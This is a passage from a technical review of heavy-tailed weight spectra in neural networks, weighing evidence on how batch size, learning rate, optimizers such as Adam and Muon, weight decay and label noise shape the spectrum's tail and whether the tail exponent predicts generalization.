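Wilson and colleagues also tracked the free energy while networks trained. For ResNet50, it followed the error on test data closely, with correlations of at least 0.92. But they used test data to get this result, because they set r from the weights at the epoch (pass through the training data) with the lowest test error. When they set r from each epoch's own weights instead, the correlation was poor.

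This choice builds in much of the agreement. Suppose only the size of the eigenvalues changes during training. With r fixed, the free energy is lowest when the average eigenvalue is 1/r, which by construction happens at the chosen epoch. If the weights steadily shrink, the free energy follows a U-shaped curve with its lowest point where the test error is lowest. Wilson and colleagues also report that the test error is lowest when κ/β is at its theoretical optimum. This follows from the same choice of r, because the ratio is proportional to the average eigenvalue. Wilson and colleagues list the need to tune r afterwards as a limitation.

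The Pythia results avoid this problem, since the correlation holds when r comes from each checkpoint's own weights. With r chosen as for the vision models, the correlation was above 0.96 for the two models in the main test. The Pythia results are better evidence, although free energy and test error may both just change steadily during training. The fitted κ rose as the models improved, which in this family of distributions means a lighter tail relative to the average. Results for other layers were mixed. In ResNet50, every layer's free energy tracked the test error well, but in most of the largest Pythia model's query–key matrices, which help determine which words influence one another, the correlation was strong but in the wrong direction.

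In a final experiment, Wilson and colleagues trained a smaller ResNet on pictures with randomly shuffled labels, so no network could do better than chance on new pictures. The High-Temperature Marchenko–Pastur distribution still fitted the trained layer very well. A spectrum of this kind can therefore develop even when the data contain no rule to learn.

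## Do learning rate, batch size and optimizer set the tail?

Martin and Mahoney tested the effect of batch size by training the small AlexNet on CIFAR10, a collection of 50,000 small colour pictures. They trained it ten times at each of nine batch sizes and kept the learning rate at 0.01. The first fully connected layer, a 4,096 by 384 matrix, changed as follows.

| Batch size | Spectrum of the layer |
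|---|---|
| 500 and 250 | Random-like |
| 100 | A small shelf of eigenvalues just above the bulk |
| 32 | A clean bulk with separate spikes |
| Between 32 and 2 | The spikes grow and spread out, and the bulk begins to decay |
| 2 | The decaying bulk almost reaches the spikes, close to a heavy tail |

The next layer, a 384 by 192 matrix, went through four of the five main phases. Accuracy on new pictures mostly rose as the batches shrank, but seems to have peaked at batch sizes slightly above the smallest. Accuracy on the training pictures was flat for batches up to about 100 and lower for larger ones. The networks with random-like spectra had therefore also learned their training examples less well, and may simply have trained too little.

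### What else changes with the batch size?

At the same learning rate, a network's weights move much further per picture when it trains on small batches. Suppose 500 pictures are split into 250 batches of two. If the steps are small, the weights barely change from one batch to the next, so the 250 steps add up to about 250 times the single step taken when all 500 pictures form one batch. Martin and Mahoney credit small batches with extracting finer correlations from the data, but the 500 pictures contain the same information either way.

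Training with smaller batches also takes more steps per pass through the data, 25,000 with batches of two compared with 100 with batches of 500. Martin and Mahoney allowed up to 100 passes but stopped a run early once its error on the training data met a criterion, so they held neither the number of steps nor passes fixed.

The third difference is noise. The optimizer uses the gradient, a list of slopes that show how the error changes with each weight. A batch gives only an estimate of the gradient, and the estimate's random error is inversely proportional to the square root of the batch size, so it is about 16 times as large for a batch of two as for a batch of 500.

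Two controls would help to separate these explanations. The first lowers the learning rate in proportion to the batch size, so that a network with batches of two trains at a learning rate of 0.00004 and its weights move about as far per picture as with batches of 500. If the heavy tail survives, distance is not the cause, and finer correlations become a more plausible explanation. The second trains with large batches for as many steps as the small-batch network took, first without and then with artificial gradient noise that matches the random error of a small batch but contains no information about the pictures. A tail that appeared only with the noise would suggest that the noise causes it, while one that appeared without it would suggest the number of steps.

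### A power law from repeated multiplication

Noise can produce power laws even when nothing in the data is extreme. Consider a model with a single weight w that predicts a number y as w times x. With a squared error, one step of stochastic gradient descent is

w ← Aw + b, with A = 1 − ηh

where η is the learning rate, h is the average of x² over the batch, and b is η times the average of xy. The quantity h is the curvature of the error, which measures how sharply the error rises as w moves away from its best value. Because h varies from batch to batch, each step multiplies the weight by a different random factor. This is multiplicative noise, and the random variation in b is additive noise.

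Suppose that h is 1 or 5 with equal probability and that η is 0.5. A is then 0.5 or −1.5. One step of each kind multiplies the size of the weight by 0.75, so the weight usually shrinks back. But ten high-curvature batches in a row, which have a probability of about 1 in 1,000, multiply it by 58. Longer runs become exponentially rarer while their effect grows exponentially, and this combination gives a power law. Its tail index μ solves

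E|A|^μ = 1

where E is the average over batches. In this example (0.5 + 1.5)/2 = 1, so μ is 1. Small changes in the settings have large effects.

| Learning rate | Examples per step | Size of A | μ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 or 1.5, equally likely | 1 |
| 0.45 | 1 | 0.55 or 1.25, equally likely | About 2.6 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.5 (75%) or 1.5 (25%) | About 3.2 |
| 0.4 | 1 | 0.6 or 1, equally likely | No power law |

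Lowering the learning rate by a tenth changes the weight's variance from infinite (μ below 2) to finite. Averaging two examples per step does the same, because the weight then grows only if both have high curvature. At a learning rate of 0.4, no batch can make the weight grow, and the power law disappears.

That exception exists only because h has an upper limit. Hodgkinson and Mahoney (2020) proved in *Multiplicative noise and heavy tails in stochastic optimization* that in linear regression with inputs that can take any value, every long-run distribution of the weights is heavy-tailed. They also extended the analysis to other optimizers and to networks. If a step has some chance of pushing even a very distant weight further away, the tail lies between two power laws under certain conditions.

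μ depends on A, and the correct answers y appear only in b, so training the one-weight model on random answers would leave μ unchanged, provided that b is not too heavy-tailed itself. In linear regression, μ depends on the learning rate, the batch size and the spread of the inputs, but not on the rule that connects inputs to answers. A deep network is more complicated, because its curvature depends on its current weights and hence on what it has already learned.

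A separate analysis appeared within days. Gürbüzbalaban, Şimşekli and Zhu (2020), in *The Heavy-Tail Phenomenon in SGD*, proved for linear regression with Gaussian inputs that μ rises with the batch size and falls as the learning rate or the variance of the inputs rises, as long as μ is at least 1. They also found the learning rate above which the weights have infinite variance,

η = 2B / (σ²(d + B + 1))

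where B is the batch size, d the number of inputs and σ² their variance. With 100 inputs of variance 1, the limit is about 0.02 for single examples and about 0.33 for batches of 20.

### Do real networks behave this way?

Gürbüzbalaban and colleagues then trained fully connected networks on handwritten digits and on CIFAR10, with learning rates from 0.0001 to 0.1 and batch sizes from 1 to 10. In every layer, the estimated μ fell as the ratio of learning rate to batch size rose. In an 11-layer VGG network, layers 2 to 8 showed the same pattern, while layers 1, 9 and 10 looked Gaussian.

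These estimates assume that the weights within a layer are independent draws from a stable distribution, a family that includes the bell curve and many power laws. The method returns an index whether or not this assumption holds, so although it shows that the shape of the weight distribution changes with the training settings, it cannot establish that the weights follow a power law. The Laplace fits reported in *SETOL* suggest that the weights in well-trained layers usually do not follow one.

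Other research assumed that the gradient noise itself is heavy-tailed. *Eliminating Sharp Minima from SGD with Truncated Heavy-tailed Noise* (2021) reports several checks of this assumption. In the networks it covers, the noise had lighter tails than any power law, between those of a normal and a log-normal distribution. The weights could still be heavy-tailed, because repeated multiplication can produce a power law from light-tailed noise, as it does in the one-weight model.

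### From weights to spectra

The theorems on multiplicative noise concern how the weights vary over a long training process or across repeated runs, whereas a weight spectrum describes a single matrix at a single moment. Suppose that, in rare runs, noise multiplies all the weights of a layer by 50. The size of the weights could then follow a power law across runs, but the spectrum's exponent α would be the same in every run because it does not depend on the weights' overall size.

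Noise would have to enlarge some directions within a matrix much more than others to give it a heavy-tailed spectrum. Hodgkinson and Mahoney describe proving that heavy tails arise in spectra as a challenging problem for future work. They say that a heavy-tailed spectrum could come from correlations between weights or from heavy-tailed individual weights, and that their results show only that the second is possible. The Laplace fits and the shuffle test suggest that the heavy-tailed spectra of well-trained layers come mostly from correlations.

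Adaptive optimizers give another reason to distinguish heavy-tailed weight fluctuations from heavy-tailed spectra. These optimizers divide each weight's step by the recent size of that weight's gradient, which limits sudden jumps. When Gürbüzbalaban and colleagues repeated their regression experiment with one of them, RMSProp, the estimated μ stayed around 2 in the vast majority of settings, which indicates nearly Gaussian weights. Hodgkinson and Mahoney likewise expect that Adam, a related optimizer that is standard for large networks, can prevent heavy-tailed fluctuations. If multiplicative noise were the main cause of heavy-tailed spectra, Adam should tend to suppress them, but experiments without any gradient noise show the opposite.

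### What noise does to the eigenvalues

Physicists have a theory for the eigenvalues of a matrix that changes at random, called Dyson Brownian motion. Aarts, Lucini and Park (2024), in *Stochastic weight matrix dynamics during learning and Dyson Brownian motion*, applied it to training. In their model, each step moves an eigenvalue λᵢ of WᵀW by the sum of three terms:

- a pull ηK from the data, where K is the slope of the error that training minimizes;
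- a repulsion from every other eigenvalue λⱼ, proportional to (η²/B) / (λᵢ − λⱼ);
- a random push, proportional to η/√B.

The pull is proportional to the learning rate η, and the variance of the random push is proportional to η²/B, where B is the batch size. The balance between them therefore depends only on η/B, so doubling both η and B should leave the final distribution of eigenvalues unchanged.

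Aarts and colleagues tested this on restricted Boltzmann machines, simple two-layer networks that learn to reproduce the statistics of their data. The weight matrices were only 10 by 10, but they trained 7,500 machines for each choice of learning rate η and batch size B. As predicted, the scatter of the eigenvalues around their target values was proportional to √(η/B), so quadrupling the learning rate doubled the scatter. When two target eigenvalues were equal, repulsion kept the learned eigenvalues slightly apart.

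In these machines the data determine where the eigenvalues lie, and the training settings determine how much they scatter. Each pair of neighbouring eigenvalues followed a flattened hump known as the Wigner semicircle, and nothing in the result resembles a power law. A follow-up, *Dyson Brownian motion and random matrix dynamics of weight matrices during learning* (2024), reports empirical support in a small language model, with further analysis in progress.

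*Decomposing SGD Dynamics in Neural Networks* (2026) gives a theory of how a student network learns from a teacher network under stochastic gradient descent. The student's spectrum is also simpler than a heavy-tailed one, with a Marchenko–Pastur bulk and spikes from the teacher's signal. So η/B could plausibly control how much eigenvalues scatter, but neither model shows that noise turns a bulk into a heavy tail.

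### Tails without noise

Kothapalli, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *From Spikes to Heavy Tails*, removed the gradient noise by using all the training examples in every step. They trained only the first layer of a student network with 1,000 inputs and 1,500 hidden units. The inputs were uncorrelated Gaussian numbers. The teacher produced each answer by projecting the input onto one fixed direction, applying a curved function, and adding a small random error.

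The initial spectrum followed the Marchenko–Pastur law. A single step of plain gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.1 barely changed it, but one with a learning rate of 2,000 created a spike. Adam needed a learning rate of only about 0.1. On its first step, Adam moves every weight by nearly the same amount and takes only the sign from the gradient. The first gradient is close to a rank-one matrix, so the signs form a rank-one pattern too. A 1,500 by 1,000 pattern with entries of size η has a singular value of

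η · √(1,500 × 1,000) ≈ 1,225η

The largest singular value of the starting noise is about √1,500 + √1,000, or 70. A learning rate near 0.06 therefore makes the first step as strong as the noise, apart from a constant that depends on Adam's settings. Larger starting weights would require a higher learning rate to match.

The heavy tail formed only after further steps, as the bulk decayed towards the spike. How long this took depended strongly on the learning rate.

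| Adam's learning rate | When the heavy tail appeared |
|---|---|
| 1 | After 10 steps |
| 0.2 | Beginning at about step 50 |
| 0.1 | By step 10,000 |
| 0.01 | Not by step 10,000, but by step 1,000,000 |

The size of each step evidently affects the spectrum, since the total distance moved does not explain these differences. Ten steps at a learning rate of 1 were enough, while 10,000 steps at 0.01 were not, even though they allow up to ten times as much movement.

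Kothapalli and colleagues found the same early tails in selected layers of VGG11 and ResNet18 after ten full-batch steps of Adam on real images. A heavy tail can appear long before a network has learned its training data well, so it is hard to treat the tail as a sign that training is nearly complete.

The artificial data contained one pattern and no correlations between the inputs, yet the spectrum developed a broad tail. Such a tail can therefore arise from one learned direction and the way large steps spread its effects, without correlations of many sizes in the data. Correlations in real data may still contribute to the tails of real networks, but a heavy tail alone is not evidence that they do.

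A heavier tail also did not always come with better accuracy. After ten steps with Adam, test error and α fell together for learning rates between 0.01 and 1, where one fitting method put α between 2 and 2.5. At rates above 100, α fell below 1.8 without a corresponding drop in test error. Kothapalli and colleagues see this as support for an ideal range of α. A simpler account fits equally well: larger steps lower α across the whole range but improve accuracy only up to a point.

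### How long does a tail take to appear?

Liu (2026), in *Dimension-Corrected Hitting Times for Heavy-Tailed Spectral Emergence in Neural Optimizer Dynamics*, turned the time to a heavy tail into a quantity to predict. Liu, who also worked on the previous study, used the same kind of teacher and student in 330 full-batch runs. For the runs that developed a tail, the number of steps was roughly

τ ≈ C · Δ^(−0.63) · d^(0.77)

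where Δ is the distance between the largest eigenvalue and the edge of the bulk after the first step, d is the number of inputs, and C is a constant. Doubling the initial gap shortens the wait by about 35%, and doubling the number of inputs lengthens it by about 70%. The formula explains 68% of the variation in the logarithm of the waiting time.

Many runs with a small gap never developed a tail during the period Liu observed. Leaving them out would make tails seem to develop faster at small gaps than they do, because only the runs that developed one in time would count. Liu therefore also fitted a survival model, which medical researchers use to account for patients who are still alive when a trial ends. This model also worked better when it included the number of inputs.

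This study defines "heavy-tailed" loosely. A run counts as heavy-tailed once its estimated exponent lies between 1.4 and 3.0, the largest eigenvalues do not dominate too much, the effective number of directions has grown, and the Kolmogorov–Smirnov score is at most 0.35. If that score is the usual distance, the fitted curve may be off by as much as 35 percentage points. The figure for AlexNet's first fully connected layer was about 5, and that layer still failed a formal test. The formula therefore predicts when the spectrum becomes broad, which may not be when it becomes a power law.

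The optimizer made a clear difference. Adam and AdamW, a version of Adam that applies weight decay separately, reached the criterion. Plain gradient descent did not reach it at any learning rate tested, and neither did a method that uses only the signs of the gradient, even though large steps produced spikes. Kothapalli and colleagues obtained heavy tails with plain gradient descent at a learning rate of 2,000, so its failure here may be due to the range of learning rates tested or to the criterion.

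Adam's formula does not create a tail by itself either. Liu proved that if every gradient is a multiple of the same rank-one matrix, Adam's steps also follow a single rank-one pattern. For a tail to form, the gradients have to change direction during training. Liu's theory assumes that they change in the way needed to fill the tail, and measurements partly support this assumption. Test error did not fall steadily as the tail grew heavier.

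*Spectral Evolution and Invariance in Linear-width Neural Networks* (2022) had already reported a similar dependence on the training method. In its two-layer networks, gradient methods with small learning rates left the spectrum almost unchanged, a larger learning rate produced one spike, and an adaptive optimizer produced a heavy tail. The heavy-tailed networks generalized best in those examples. Since the optimizer changed along with the tail, the comparison does not show which one was responsible for the better generalization.

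### Weight decay

Theories of noisy training differ on the effect of weight decay, which shrinks all the weights a little at each step. Hodgkinson and Mahoney expect more weight decay to make the tails of the weights heavier. *Emergence of heavy tails in homogenized stochastic gradient descent* (2024) derives bounds on μ that rise with weight decay, which suggests that more decay makes the tails lighter. Its bounds are consistent with the other theories on learning rate and batch size.

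The one-weight model suggests why. Weight decay of strength δ changes A to

A = 1 − η(h + δ)

At a learning rate of 0.45, a decay of 0.1 changes the two sizes of A from 0.55 and 1.25 to about 0.51 and 1.30. This lowers μ from about 2.6 to 2.2, so the tail becomes heavier. In this model, the weight grows only when a step overshoots the best value and lands further from it than it started, and decay makes the overshoot larger. Homogenized stochastic gradient descent replaces the separate steps with continuous motion, which cannot overshoot, so decay only pulls the weights back. Which description suits a real network probably depends on the size of its steps.

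The evidence on spectra comes from the small AlexNet, which Martin and Mahoney trained with either an ordinary penalty on large weights or dropout. In both cases the stable rank fell further than it did without regularization, so the largest eigenvalue made up a larger share of the sum of all eigenvalues. With dropout, the spikes also moved to much larger values. Networks trained on the same data with the same batch size can therefore have different spectra if their regularization differs.

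### Adam and Muon

The sharpest contrast between optimizers involves Muon, a newer method used to train large language models such as Kimi K2. Muon keeps a running average of the gradients for each weight matrix and sets all the singular values of that average to about 1. If the average has singular values of 10, 1 and 0.1, plain gradient descent moves the weights 100 times as far in the first direction as in the third, while Muon moves them about equally far in all three.

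A formula from Pang, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *HTMuon*, connects this to the tail exponent. If the k-th largest singular value of a matrix is proportional to k^(−s), then

α = 1 + 1/(2s)

With s = 0.5, α is 2. As s approaches 0, the singular values become equal and α grows without limit. Muon's steps have nearly equal singular values, so each step has an extremely light tail. The spectrum of the weights need not be flat, however, because the weights are a sum of many steps, and directions that recur across steps accumulate.

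Weight decay limits this accumulation. For a square matrix, each Muon step adds at most η to the largest singular value, and decay of strength δ removes ηδ times its current size. These balance when the singular value equals 1/δ, so with a decay of 0.1, no singular value can settle above about 10, whatever the data contain. Muon and weight decay together impose an upper cutoff on the spectrum. The limit of η per step does not apply to Adam, where the largest singular value of a step can reach η√(NM), or 1,000η for a 1,000 by 1,000 matrix.

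Muon produced flatter spectra than Adam or AdamW in two studies. *Muon Outperforms Adam in Tail-End Associative Memory Learning* (2025) compares small transformers trained from ten random starts. Muon spread the weights more evenly over the available directions than Adam did from the beginning of training, while the evenness of Adam's spectra fluctuated. *Muon Optimizes Under Spectral Norm Constraints* (2025) reports a similar contrast in a LLaMA language model with 0.5 billion weights. Muon kept the singular values of three attention matrices within a regular pattern, and AdamW did not.

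*Spectrally Targeted Muon* (2026) applies Muon's equalization only to an update's singular values above or below a chosen threshold. Equalizing only the large ones was enough to keep the weight spectrum stable. The directions with the largest singular values would otherwise dominate the update, and they change the spectrum most. The paper adds that the weight decay needed to balance the updates differs between optimizers and changes during training, so giving Adam and Muon the same decay setting does not give them the same effective decay.

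Pang and colleagues found that LLaMA models trained on web text had lower perplexity with Muon than with Adam, meaning that they predicted the next piece of text better. If a smaller α meant a better model regardless of the optimizer, the models trained with Muon should have done worse.

| Weights in the model | Adam | AdamW | Muon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 million | 32.21 | 31.85 | 28.80 |
| 135 million | 23.01 | 23.33 | 22.23 |
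| 350 million | 17.11 | 16.96 | 16.81 |
| 1 billion | 15.22 | 15.11 | 14.33 |

Pang and colleagues nevertheless argue that Muon's light tails limit its performance. In the two smallest models, Muon gave a higher average α and a higher perplexity than COSMOS, a variant of Muon, which supports the theory. The comparison with Adam counts against it, though flatness and α are different measurements, and the evidence that Muon's spectra are flatter than Adam's comes from other models. Even so, α is a poor basis for choosing between networks trained with different optimizers, because the optimizer can change the spectrum and the accuracy in unrelated ways.

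An optimizer's effect on the spectrum also depends on the task, so knowing the optimizer is not enough to predict the spectrum. In *The Spectral Dynamics and Noise Geometry of Muon* (2026), AdamW sharply lowered the stable rank of a small language model trained on Shakespeare, while Muon preserved it and reached a lower error on held-out text. In a small vision transformer with a matched design and training budget, AdamW did not sharply lower the stable rank, and it outperformed Muon. The paper's explanation is that Muon's equal movement in all directions helps when a task needs many of them, but can be useless or harmful when a few are enough.

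## Does the tail change when the task changes?

To separate the effect of the task from that of the training procedure, one can train the same network twice, changing only the data or the labels and keeping the optimizer, learning rate, batch size and number of steps the same. The two spectra should differ if the tail reflects correlations learned from the data, as Martin and Mahoney hold, and should look much alike if the training settings alone produce the tail.

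Heavy-tailed self-regularization does not predict which way α should move when a network memorizes random labels, since such a network could count as poorly trained (a large α) or as overfitted (an α below 2). The rival account is compatible with some difference in α, because a network with no rule to learn keeps making errors for longer, so its gradients stay large and its weights move further in the same number of steps.

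The inputs can also shape a spectrum when there is no rule to learn. In the first layer, an example with input x changes the weights by a multiple of exᵀ, where e lists the error signals of the layer's units. Over n examples, these changes add up to

G = e₁x₁ᵀ + e₂x₂ᵀ + … + eₙxₙᵀ

Suppose the error signals are random and independent of the inputs, which is roughly true at the start of training on random labels. The expected value of GᵀG is then proportional to the sum of the matrices xᵢxᵢᵀ, which records how the inputs vary together. If the pictures vary 100 times as much along one direction as along another, the expected squared change in the weights is also 100 times as large along the first.

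*What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?* (Maennel, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues, 2020) derives an alignment of this kind between the main directions of the weights and those of the data. Even after accounting for simple effects such as the size of the weights, the researchers also found that networks first trained on randomly labelled pictures learned later tasks faster than new networks did. Since many image collections have power-law correlations, a heavy tail could come from the pictures alone. Changing the labels while keeping the pictures therefore isolates the effect of the rule linking pictures to labels, whereas new pictures could change the tail by themselves.

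### True and random labels

In *Approaching Deep Learning through the Spectral Dynamics of Weights*, Yunis, Patel and colleagues (2024) trained a four-layer network on CIFAR10 with either the true labels or random ones. Both versions used stochastic gradient descent with the same constant learning rate for 300 passes through the data, and both reached zero training error.

Yunis and colleagues measured the effective rank, which shows how evenly a matrix spreads its strength over its directions. They divide each singular value by the sum of all R of them to get shares pᵢ, and compute

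−(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + …) / R

Four equal singular values give an effective rank of 0.35, while the values 10, 1, 1 and 1 give 0.20. The inner layers ended with a low effective rank when trained on true labels and a much higher one when trained on random labels. The strongest directions of neighbouring layers also lined up under true labels, but under random labels this alignment appeared and then vanished. Yunis and colleagues suggest this happens because pictures of one class share structure, so a few directions can serve many examples. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (Yunis, 2026) includes this work as a thesis chapter, so the thesis is not an independent test.

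*Spectral Weight Decay* (2026) examines the same link by using a form of weight decay that lowers the effective rank. When 60% of the training labels for handwritten digits were random, accuracy on clean test images was almost 18 percentage points higher than with ordinary weight decay, and the network memorized fewer wrong labels. Limiting the rank therefore seems to hinder memorization. However, effective rank depends on the whole spectrum, whereas α describes the slope of the upper tail. A low effective rank shows that a few directions dominate, which can happen without the tail following a particular slope.

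Loftus (2026), in *Spectral Signatures of Data Quality*, measured α itself. The main experiment used a small fully connected network trained on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. The network predicted the given label for more than 99% of its training examples, whether the labels were true or shuffled. The table describes the network's input layer, which has 784 inputs and 512 outputs.

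| | Untrained | True labels | Shuffled labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on new digits | – | 98.3% | 9.9% |
| Eigenvalues above the Marchenko–Pastur edge | 0% | 6.4% | 76% |
| Distance from the best Marchenko–Pastur fit | 0.006 | 0.07 | 0.23 |
| α | 6.5 | 2.1 | 3.5 |
| Effective rank | 0.72 | 0.61 | 0.47 |

The labels changed the spectrum. Both networks were trained on the same pictures, so correlations among the inputs cannot explain the difference by themselves. The length of training cannot easily explain it either, because the gap remained when Loftus compared the two networks at equal training error.

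The effect of the labels on α is harder to interpret. A larger α usually means a spectrum closer to noise, yet the network with shuffled labels has both the larger α and the spectrum further from noise. The fitting method probably explains this. Loftus computes α from the largest 10% of the eigenvalues, or 51 of them. With true labels, only about 33 eigenvalues lie above the bulk, so the fit includes part of the bulk as well as a few high spikes, which makes α small. With shuffled labels, 389 eigenvalues lie above the bulk, and the top 51 differ less from one another. In this layer, α may therefore reflect the number of spikes more than the slope of a power law. These α values also can't be compared directly with WeightWatcher's, because WeightWatcher chooses the start of the tail separately for each layer.

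The effective rank also fell further with shuffled labels, the opposite of what Yunis and colleagues found. The two groups define the measure slightly differently, but the choice of layer probably matters more. Loftus also trained a convolutional network on CIFAR10, and the results for its large fully connected layer matched those of Yunis and colleagues. With true labels, that layer had an effective rank of 0.69 and an α of 2.1. With shuffled labels, the values were 0.93 and 6.1. Memorizing barely changed the layer's rank and mainly affected the convolutional layers instead. In the deepest of these, 84% of the eigenvalues were outliers, compared with 49% with true labels. Averaging over all the layers would mix these opposite effects.

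### Does a task-dependent exponent measure quality?

Loftus next replaced between 0% and 100% of the MNIST labels with random ones, at 21 evenly spaced levels with three runs each. A straight line based on the α of one middle layer predicted accuracy at noise levels left out of the fit with an R² of 0.984. With the best norm in place of α, the R² was only 0.149.

This result is weaker evidence about network quality than it looks. Only label noise varied, and it largely determined the accuracy, so any quantity that changes steadily with label noise would predict accuracy well. To test whether α also predicts accuracy among networks trained on the same data, Loftus trained 180 configurations on clean labels, varying the width, depth, learning rate and weight decay. The R² of α fell to 0.167, slightly below the 0.219 for the overall size of the weights. Accuracy ranged only from 91.1% to 98.6%,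 which makes it hard for any measure to predict, but Loftus reports the same failure on CIFAR10, where accuracy ranged from 62.7% to 78.8%.

A measure can thus depend strongly on the task and still be a poor guide to which network has learned the task better. Loftus therefore recommends using α to detect bad labels. After calibration on artificial noise, the detector was used to estimate the share of human labelling mistakes in versions of CIFAR10. Its estimate was off by 3% when about 9% of the labels were wrong, and by 9% when about 40% were. The detector must be recalibrated for each network and training procedure, because these also affect α.

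### Harder tasks

In *Impact of classification difficulty on the weight matrices spectra in Deep Learning*, Meng and Yao (2021) generated classes of points scattered around different centres, and made the task harder by moving the centres closer together. They kept the network, the learning rate, the batch size of 64 and the 248 passes through the data the same. These are their results for a five-layer network with 100 inputs and eight classes, where guessing would be right 12.5% of the time.

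| Distance between class centres, in standard deviations of the noise | Final accuracy on new points | Spectrum of the second layer |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 20% | Heavy-tailed |
| 1.4 | 27% | Heavy-tailed |
| 2.1 | 45% | Heavy-tailed |
| 4.2 | 88% | In transition |
| 6.4 | 99% | Marchenko–Pastur |

The heavy tails appeared where accuracy was lowest. Martin and Mahoney could fairly answer that their theory compares networks trained on the same task, but then a heavy tail is a sign of quality only once we know how hard the task was. Meng and Yao say a heavy tail can be a warning that the network is overfitting poor data or a sign that it has extracted complex features from good data. The spectrum alone does not show which is the case.

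Their comparison of real datasets gave a similar result. At a batch size of 16, three image classifiers reached 99% accuracy on MNIST with spectra which the researchers class as light-tailed. On CIFAR10, the same designs reached 64%, 76% and 81%, with heavy tails. The images changed along with the rule, so this comparison cannot separate their effects. Heavy tails also became more common when the artificial data had more classes. But each class had 7,500 training examples, so networks trained on eight classes took four times as many training steps as those trained on two, which could also explain the increase.

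These findings seem to contradict Loftus, who found a larger α, and so a lighter tail, when the labels were bad. The conflict comes mostly from different definitions. Meng and Yao sort spectra by their shape and their distance from the Marchenko–Pastur law instead of fitting α. The MNIST network's results match theirs on that distance, since shuffled labels moved its input layer more than three times as far from the law. In both studies, data that are hard to fit push the spectrum away from noise, but whether the tail then counts as heavier depends on the measure.

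Meng and Yao also repeated the experiment with other batch sizes, so theirs is one of the few studies to vary both the task and a training setting. For the same layer, the boundaries between spectrum types moved as follows.

| Batch size | Heavy-tailed up to a distance of | Marchenko–Pastur from a distance of |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 3.9 | 6.0 |
| 64 | 2.5 | 5.2 |
| 256 | 1.6 | 4.0 |

At a distance of 3, the spectrum was heavy-tailed with batches of 32 but not with batches of 64 or 256. In a second, wider network, batches of 256 gave light tails even for the hardest tasks. The tail therefore depends on both the task and the batch size, and either can hide the effect of the other.

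How far the weights move during training could explain part of both effects. When the classes are far apart, the network soon gets them right, its gradients shrink, and its weights stay close to their random starting values, but when the classes overlap, it has to memorize individual points and its weights keep moving. Smaller batches also move the weights further per pass through the data. The spectrum may therefore mainly reflect this distance, and the task would matter because it determines how large the distance is. The comparisons by Loftus and by Meng and Yao do not hold the distance fixed, so they cannot rule this out.

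### Memorizing first, generalizing later

In grokking, the data and the training settings stay the same while the network goes from memorizing to generalizing. In *Grokking and Generalization Collapse*, Prakash and Martin (2025) trained a network on digits without weight decay, starting from weights eight times the usual size. It fitted its training examples within about 100,000 steps. Accuracy on new digits peaked at about a million steps and fell to about 50% by ten million.

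α fell throughout, in both layers. Prakash and Martin compared this decline with four other measures. The norm of the weights kept rising. The share of inactive units also kept rising, with only a slight dip near the peak. A measure of the entropy of the weights fell sharply during the collapse, as it was supposed to do when a network starts to generalize. The last measure, the sensitivity of the outputs to deleting a tenth of the weights, stayed low. None of the four marked the collapse clearly.

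The evidence for Prakash and Martin's claim that α is an early warning is thin. They describe the first improvement in accuracy as coinciding with a drop in α, so α gave no advance warning of it. They say the later fall of α below 2 both preceded and coincided with the collapse in accuracy, but not how many steps earlier it began. When accuracy peaked, α was still 3.6 in one layer and 2.3 in the other.

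They also object that a steadily rising measure, such as the share of inactive units, can't serve as a warning unless one knows the value at which trouble starts. The same objection applies to a steadily falling α. They answer that theory sets the threshold at 2, but *SETOL* takes that value from observations of good networks.

A run with weight decay gives better support for α as a signal. Accuracy fell slightly after its peak and then held steady, while the average α levelled off near 2. Correlation traps were less reliable. Prakash and Martin counted two in the first layer and one in the second at the end of training, although accuracy had not collapsed. In their extended 2026 version, they nevertheless treat the traps as the main signal and α as a secondary one.

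Yunis and colleagues studied grokking in a one-layer transformer trained on modular addition. When they trained it on 30% of the possible sums with strong weight decay, the effective rank of all the weight matrices fell just as the error on new sums dropped. With the same 30% but no weight decay, the network neither generalized nor developed low-rank weights. With 90% of the sums and no weight decay, it generalized and its weights became low-rank, so changing only the amount of data changed the spectrum.

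The rank is low because networks can solve modular addition by combining a few waves of different frequencies, which takes only a few directions in each matrix. This could also explain why Prakash and Martin's modular addition network had extremely heavy-tailed spectra, with just one or a few very large eigenvalues at its best accuracy. They interpret these spectra as a sign of memorization, but a simpler interpretation is that the rule itself needs only a few directions. If so, the best exponent would differ from task to task.

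### A target with its own power law

*Scaling Laws and Spectra of Shallow Neural Networks* (Defilippis, Xu and colleagues, 2025) gives a theory in which the task determines the tail. Its main model is a two-layer network that squares each hidden unit's value and adds up the squares. Apart from constants, the network's output depends on the weights only through the matrix S = WᵀW, so the weight spectrum is also the spectrum of the function it computes.

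A teacher of the same kind supplies the answers, with some random error. The i-th largest eigenvalue of the teacher's matrix S* is proportional to i^(−γ), with γ > 1/2. The d inputs are uncorrelated Gaussian numbers, so any power law in the student must come from the teacher's rule. The student minimizes its squared error on n examples plus a weight-decay penalty.

Defilippis and colleagues find that the student's spectrum is a blurred and trimmed copy of the teacher's. One takes S*, adds a random symmetric matrix of strength δ, subtracts a constant t from every eigenvalue, and sets negative results to zero. The noise δ reflects the errors in the answers and the limited number of examples, while t comes from weight decay. A teacher eigenvalue s larger than δ then appears in the student at

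s + δ²/s − t

and the bulk ends at 2δ − t. With δ = 1 and t = 0.5, for example, teacher eigenvalues of 4 and 2 appear at 3.75 and 2.0. A teacher eigenvalue of 0.8 disappears into the bulk, which ends at 1.5.

The student's error has three parts: the noise it has learned (the bulk), the teacher's patterns it has missed (those hidden in the bulk), and inaccuracies in the patterns it has found (the outliers). When weight decay is weak, adding data changes the spectrum and the error as follows.

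| Number of examples n | Student's spectrum | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Far below d | Almost all eigenvalues are zero | As bad as learning nothing |
| Moderately above d | A bulk and some outliers | Falls as more outliers emerge |
| Closer to d² | A bulk and more outliers | Rises as the student fits the errors in the answers |
| Well above d² | A shrinking bulk whose edge merges with the outliers | Falls in proportion to d²/n |
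| Well above d^(2γ + 1) | A heavy tail that copies the teacher's | Falls in proportion to d²/n, now the best possible rate |

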